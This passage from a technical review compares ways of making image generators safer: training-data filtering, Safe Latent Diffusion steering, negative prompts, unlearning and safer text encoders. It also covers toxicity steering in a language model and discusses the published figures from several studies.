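The simpler alternative is a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in ordinary guidance with the list. It lowered the flagged share to 18 percent, about as much as SLD's medium setting, but usually changed the picture substantially. SLD's strong setting worsened FID from 14.4 to 18.3, although people rated its images as equal to or better than the originals in 63 percent of comparisons.

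### Stable Diffusion 2.0 with and without steering

The filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 covered the image model's training data but not the text encoder's. Schramowski and colleagues ran SLD on both the filtered and unfiltered versions of Stable Diffusion, which gave them results for filtering alone, steering alone and the two together.

| Images flagged | Neither (1.4) | Filtering alone (2.0) | Steering alone (1.4 with SLD) | Both (2.0 with SLD) |
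|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, country prompts | 36% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Sexual prompts in I2P | 35% | 29% | 6% | 5% |
| All prompts in I2P | 39% | 40% | 9% | 10% |

The two I2P rows use the maximum setting, while the figure of 9 percent for country prompts matches the strong one.

Version 2.0 produced two thirds less nudity for the country prompts, but only about a sixth fewer flagged images for the sexual prompts. One plausible reason is that "japanese body" does not specify nudity, so the result depends on what the training images usually show, whereas many sexual prompts at least imply it. Q16 also flags images for reasons other than nudity, which makes any effect of the filter look smaller. Over the whole benchmark, version 2.0 was no safer than 1.4. Flagged images rose from 40 to 44 percent for the hate prompts and from 34 to 40 percent for harassment, which the filter did not target.

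Steering alone did better than filtering alone in every row. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but their figures support this only for sexual content. Over all prompts, the combination left 10 percent and steering alone left 9 percent. They published only the country test's average for version 2.0, so it is unclear whether Japan still stood out after filtering.

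If filtering weakened steering, SLD should have removed a smaller proportion of the flagged images in version 2.0. The results for the sexual prompts show no sign of this:

| Steering | Flagged, 1.4 | Share left, 1.4 | Flagged, 2.0 | Share left, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| Weak | 23% | 66% | 18% | 62% |
| Medium | 14% | 40% | 12% | 41% |
| Strong | 9% | 26% | 8% | 28% |
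| Maximum | 6% | 17% | 5% | 17% |

The country prompts gave a different result. Steering reduced the share of nude images from 36 to 9 percent in version 1.4, a quarter of the original rate, but only from 12 to 6 percent in version 2.0, half the original rate. The filtered model may have responded less to the word "nudity". But the filter may also have already prevented the cases that SLD would have fixed most easily, and any false alarms from NudeNet would make up a larger share of the count when few images are nude.

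### Other differences between the versions

Besides filtering the data, the developers of version 2.0 changed the text encoder and trained the image model from scratch. The prompts also favour the newer version. Schramowski and colleagues found them by searching for images that earlier versions had made, so they selected prompts on which those versions had failed. A different model would probably have failed on fewer of them even without a filter.

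Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) provide a closer comparison in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*. They ran I2P on 11 models with negative prompts and with semantic guidance, a method related to SLD. One of the models was Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained further from version 2.0 with the same encoder but a much looser filter. The table gives the share of flagged images for the sexual prompts.

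| Version | No mitigation | Negative prompt | Semantic guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 2.0 (strict filter) | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| 2.1 (looser filter) | 22% | 5% | 3% |

Loosening the filter did not increase sexual output, and both kinds of steering worked slightly better afterwards. This fits the idea that some exposure to unwanted images helps steering. But differences of one point are weak evidence, and the extra training could also have caused them.

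The same study suggests that the text encoder matters a great deal. MultiFusion uses the image model of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a more powerful text encoder. Over all prompts, semantic guidance lowered the share of images flagged from 31 to 4 percent for MultiFusion and from 38 to 12 percent for version 1.4. With guidance, these two models differed more than any two versions of Stable Diffusion did, so the comparison between 1.4 and 2.0 can't isolate the filter's effect.

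Figures from the two studies also can't be compared with each other, because the studies measured version 1.4 on the same sexual prompts and got 35 and 29 percent. That difference is as large as the apparent benefit of version 2.0 in either study.

### Whether steering needs the unwanted data

Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from training data. They argue that a model must learn a concept to avoid it, so complete removal would make it harder to steer the model away from related content. Brack and colleagues repeat the argument and add that steering, like Fair Diffusion, can adapt to a new definition without new data or a new model.

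The formula for the safety term supports the first step. If the model had learned nothing about the words in S, it would make the same prediction with them as with the empty prompt, so γ would be zero and steering would do nothing. But a model that had never learned what nudity looks like would also have difficulty drawing it, and might not need steering. The argument matters most for a model that can still draw the unwanted content but no longer connects it with the words in S.

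The generator that Friedrich and colleagues trained without any flagged images may be such a model. It still produced unsafe images for 16.6 percent of their test prompts. They suspect that it combines harmless things from its training images into unsafe scenes. They also tried to remove an "unsafe direction" from the prompt's embedding in this model. The unsafe share was 15.6 percent before the change and 16.8 percent after it, each with a margin of about one point, and removing a random direction gave 15.4 percent. This failure matches the argument's prediction, but they did not try the same edit on a model trained with unsafe images, so the method may not work on any model.

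Another part of the same study gives the opposite impression. Friedrich and colleagues trained generators on two datasets, pairing each dataset with both ordinary CLIP and SafeCLIP, a version of the encoder retrained to remove its unsafe associations.

| Text encoder | 1.2% unsafe training images | No flagged training images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.5% unsafe output | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

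SafeCLIP lowered the unsafe share by 5.5 points with the original data and by 5.1 points with the filtered data, so the safer encoder helped about as much after filtering. The exact figures are uncertain because each comes from a single trained model. When the team retrained the filtered model with its standard encoder and different random seeds, its average unsafe share ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 percent. SafeCLIP is also a different kind of mitigation from SLD, which steers a finished generator, because the team trained a new generator for each encoder.

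### Models made to forget

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested steering on models fine-tuned to suppress a concept (unlearning). They made Stable Diffusion 1.4 forget nudity or violence to four different degrees, then added SLD at the medium setting. The table shows the percentage of test images that a classifier labeled safe.

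| Strength of forgetting | Violence, forgetting alone | Violence, with SLD | Nudity, forgetting alone | Nudity, with SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 18.7 | 58.0 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| Second | 61.3 | 76.0 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Third | 75.3 | 77.3 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| Strongest | 60.7 | 56.0 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

For violence, SLD added 39 points to the weakest model, but the gain shrank as the forgetting got stronger and ended as a loss of about 5 points. Shin and colleagues describe the benefit of adding steering as marginal, which is true of the third model but not of the weakest. The shrinking gain is what we would expect if steering depends on the model's response to words such as "bleeding". The last row needs caution because the strongest unlearning for violence also changed the pictures drastically. For nudity, SLD added 5 points at most, which could be chance with only 95 prompts.

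The team then replaced the list of words with an embedding, which they adjusted until the unlearned model could use it to reconstruct harmful images. This shows that the model could still generate the concept. Steering away from this embedding raised the second model's share of safe images for nudity from 71.6 to 99.0 percent, but it also moved the images further from the originals.

Steering therefore needs some representation of the unwanted concept, though not necessarily a word. Someone still has to keep harmful images to find the embedding. In tests on digits and small photographs, Koulischer and colleagues instead got the direction to avoid from a separate model trained on the unwanted class. A developer could perhaps filter the main model's data and train a small helper model on the removed images. The main model in their tests had also been trained on the unwanted class, so they did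 not test that arrangement.

Unlearning is also only an indirect test of filtering, because an unlearned model was trained on the unwanted images before fine-tuning weakened the link between them and the words. A filtered model may never have formed that link.

### Toxic text in a language model

The most direct test of the argument comes from language models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then steered each model by shifting some of its internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two test sets.

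| Steering | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With even weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with the strongest steering. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between settings with similar prediction loss. With weak steering, the model trained on toxic text had lower toxicity and lower loss (2.65 against 2.72) than the clean model with medium steering.

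Li and colleagues think the toxic text helped the model form a clearer internal representation of toxicity, separate from other concepts. To support this, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the model's activations. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for a model trained with 25 percent toxic data than for the clean model, and more of them were highly accurate. When toxic data exceeded 10 percent, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below the clean model's level.

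This is good evidence that unwanted data can make steering more effective, but it is uncertain whether the finding carries over to images. Li and colleagues found their direction from labelled examples of toxic text, while SLD relies on the prompt to identify the concept. They also added toxic text to a clean collection rather than filtering a mixed one. A filter that misses some unwanted images may leave enough for steering to work, as the results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggest.

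### Which safeguard lasts longer

The choice between filtering and SLD depends on how easily users can undo each method, as well as on how well it performs in tests. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch SLD off or, as Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge, reverse its direction to produce mainly inappropriate images. Friedrich and colleagues consider filtering more durable for open models because nobody can remove it by changing a setting.

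Later training can still undo part of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,000 attractive images that all four of their safety classifiers had labeled safe. The share of unsafe images from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. The share also rose for the models trained on more unsafe data. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning probably made all the models better at drawing realistic scenes, including unsafe ones.

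### The missing experiment

No experiment on image generators appears to have tested both filtered and unfiltered training data, each with and without SLD, while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this by adding a safety term to each of the generators that Friedrich and colleagues released and comparing them at several strengths of the term.

The comparison would have to test separately whether filtering makes steering less effective and whether it makes the steered model less safe. Suppose steering leaves a quarter of the unsafe output in the model trained on the original data, lowering it from 20.6 to about 5.2 percent. The filtered model starts at 16.6 percent, so it would end up less safe only if steering left more than 31 percent of its unsafe output. If steering left 28 percent, Schramowski and colleagues would be right that filtering makes steering less effective,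 but the filtered model would still be safer. In the country test on Stable Diffusion, steering likewise gave a smaller proportional gain in version 2.0, but that version still had the lowest share of nudity.

With 10,000 images per model, the margin of error on a share of 5 percent is about 0.4 percentage points. The variation between training runs is much larger, so each condition would need several separately trained models.

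A test of demographic bias would require new generators, because the released ones were trained mostly on synthetic images, which may not repeat the web's associations between nationality and nudity. Friedrich and colleagues trained one model on 1.5 million filtered web images, and its unsafe share was 23.1 percent, but they did not train an unfiltered counterpart. A full experiment would train generators on unfiltered, filtered, and filtered and reweighted versions of the same web data, repeat the country prompts, and count the people drawn for neutral prompts. OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 removed more images of women than of men, and steering away from "nudity" might reduce the number of women again. If both happened, a model could pass every safety test while producing fewer women in pictures of lawyers and chief executives.
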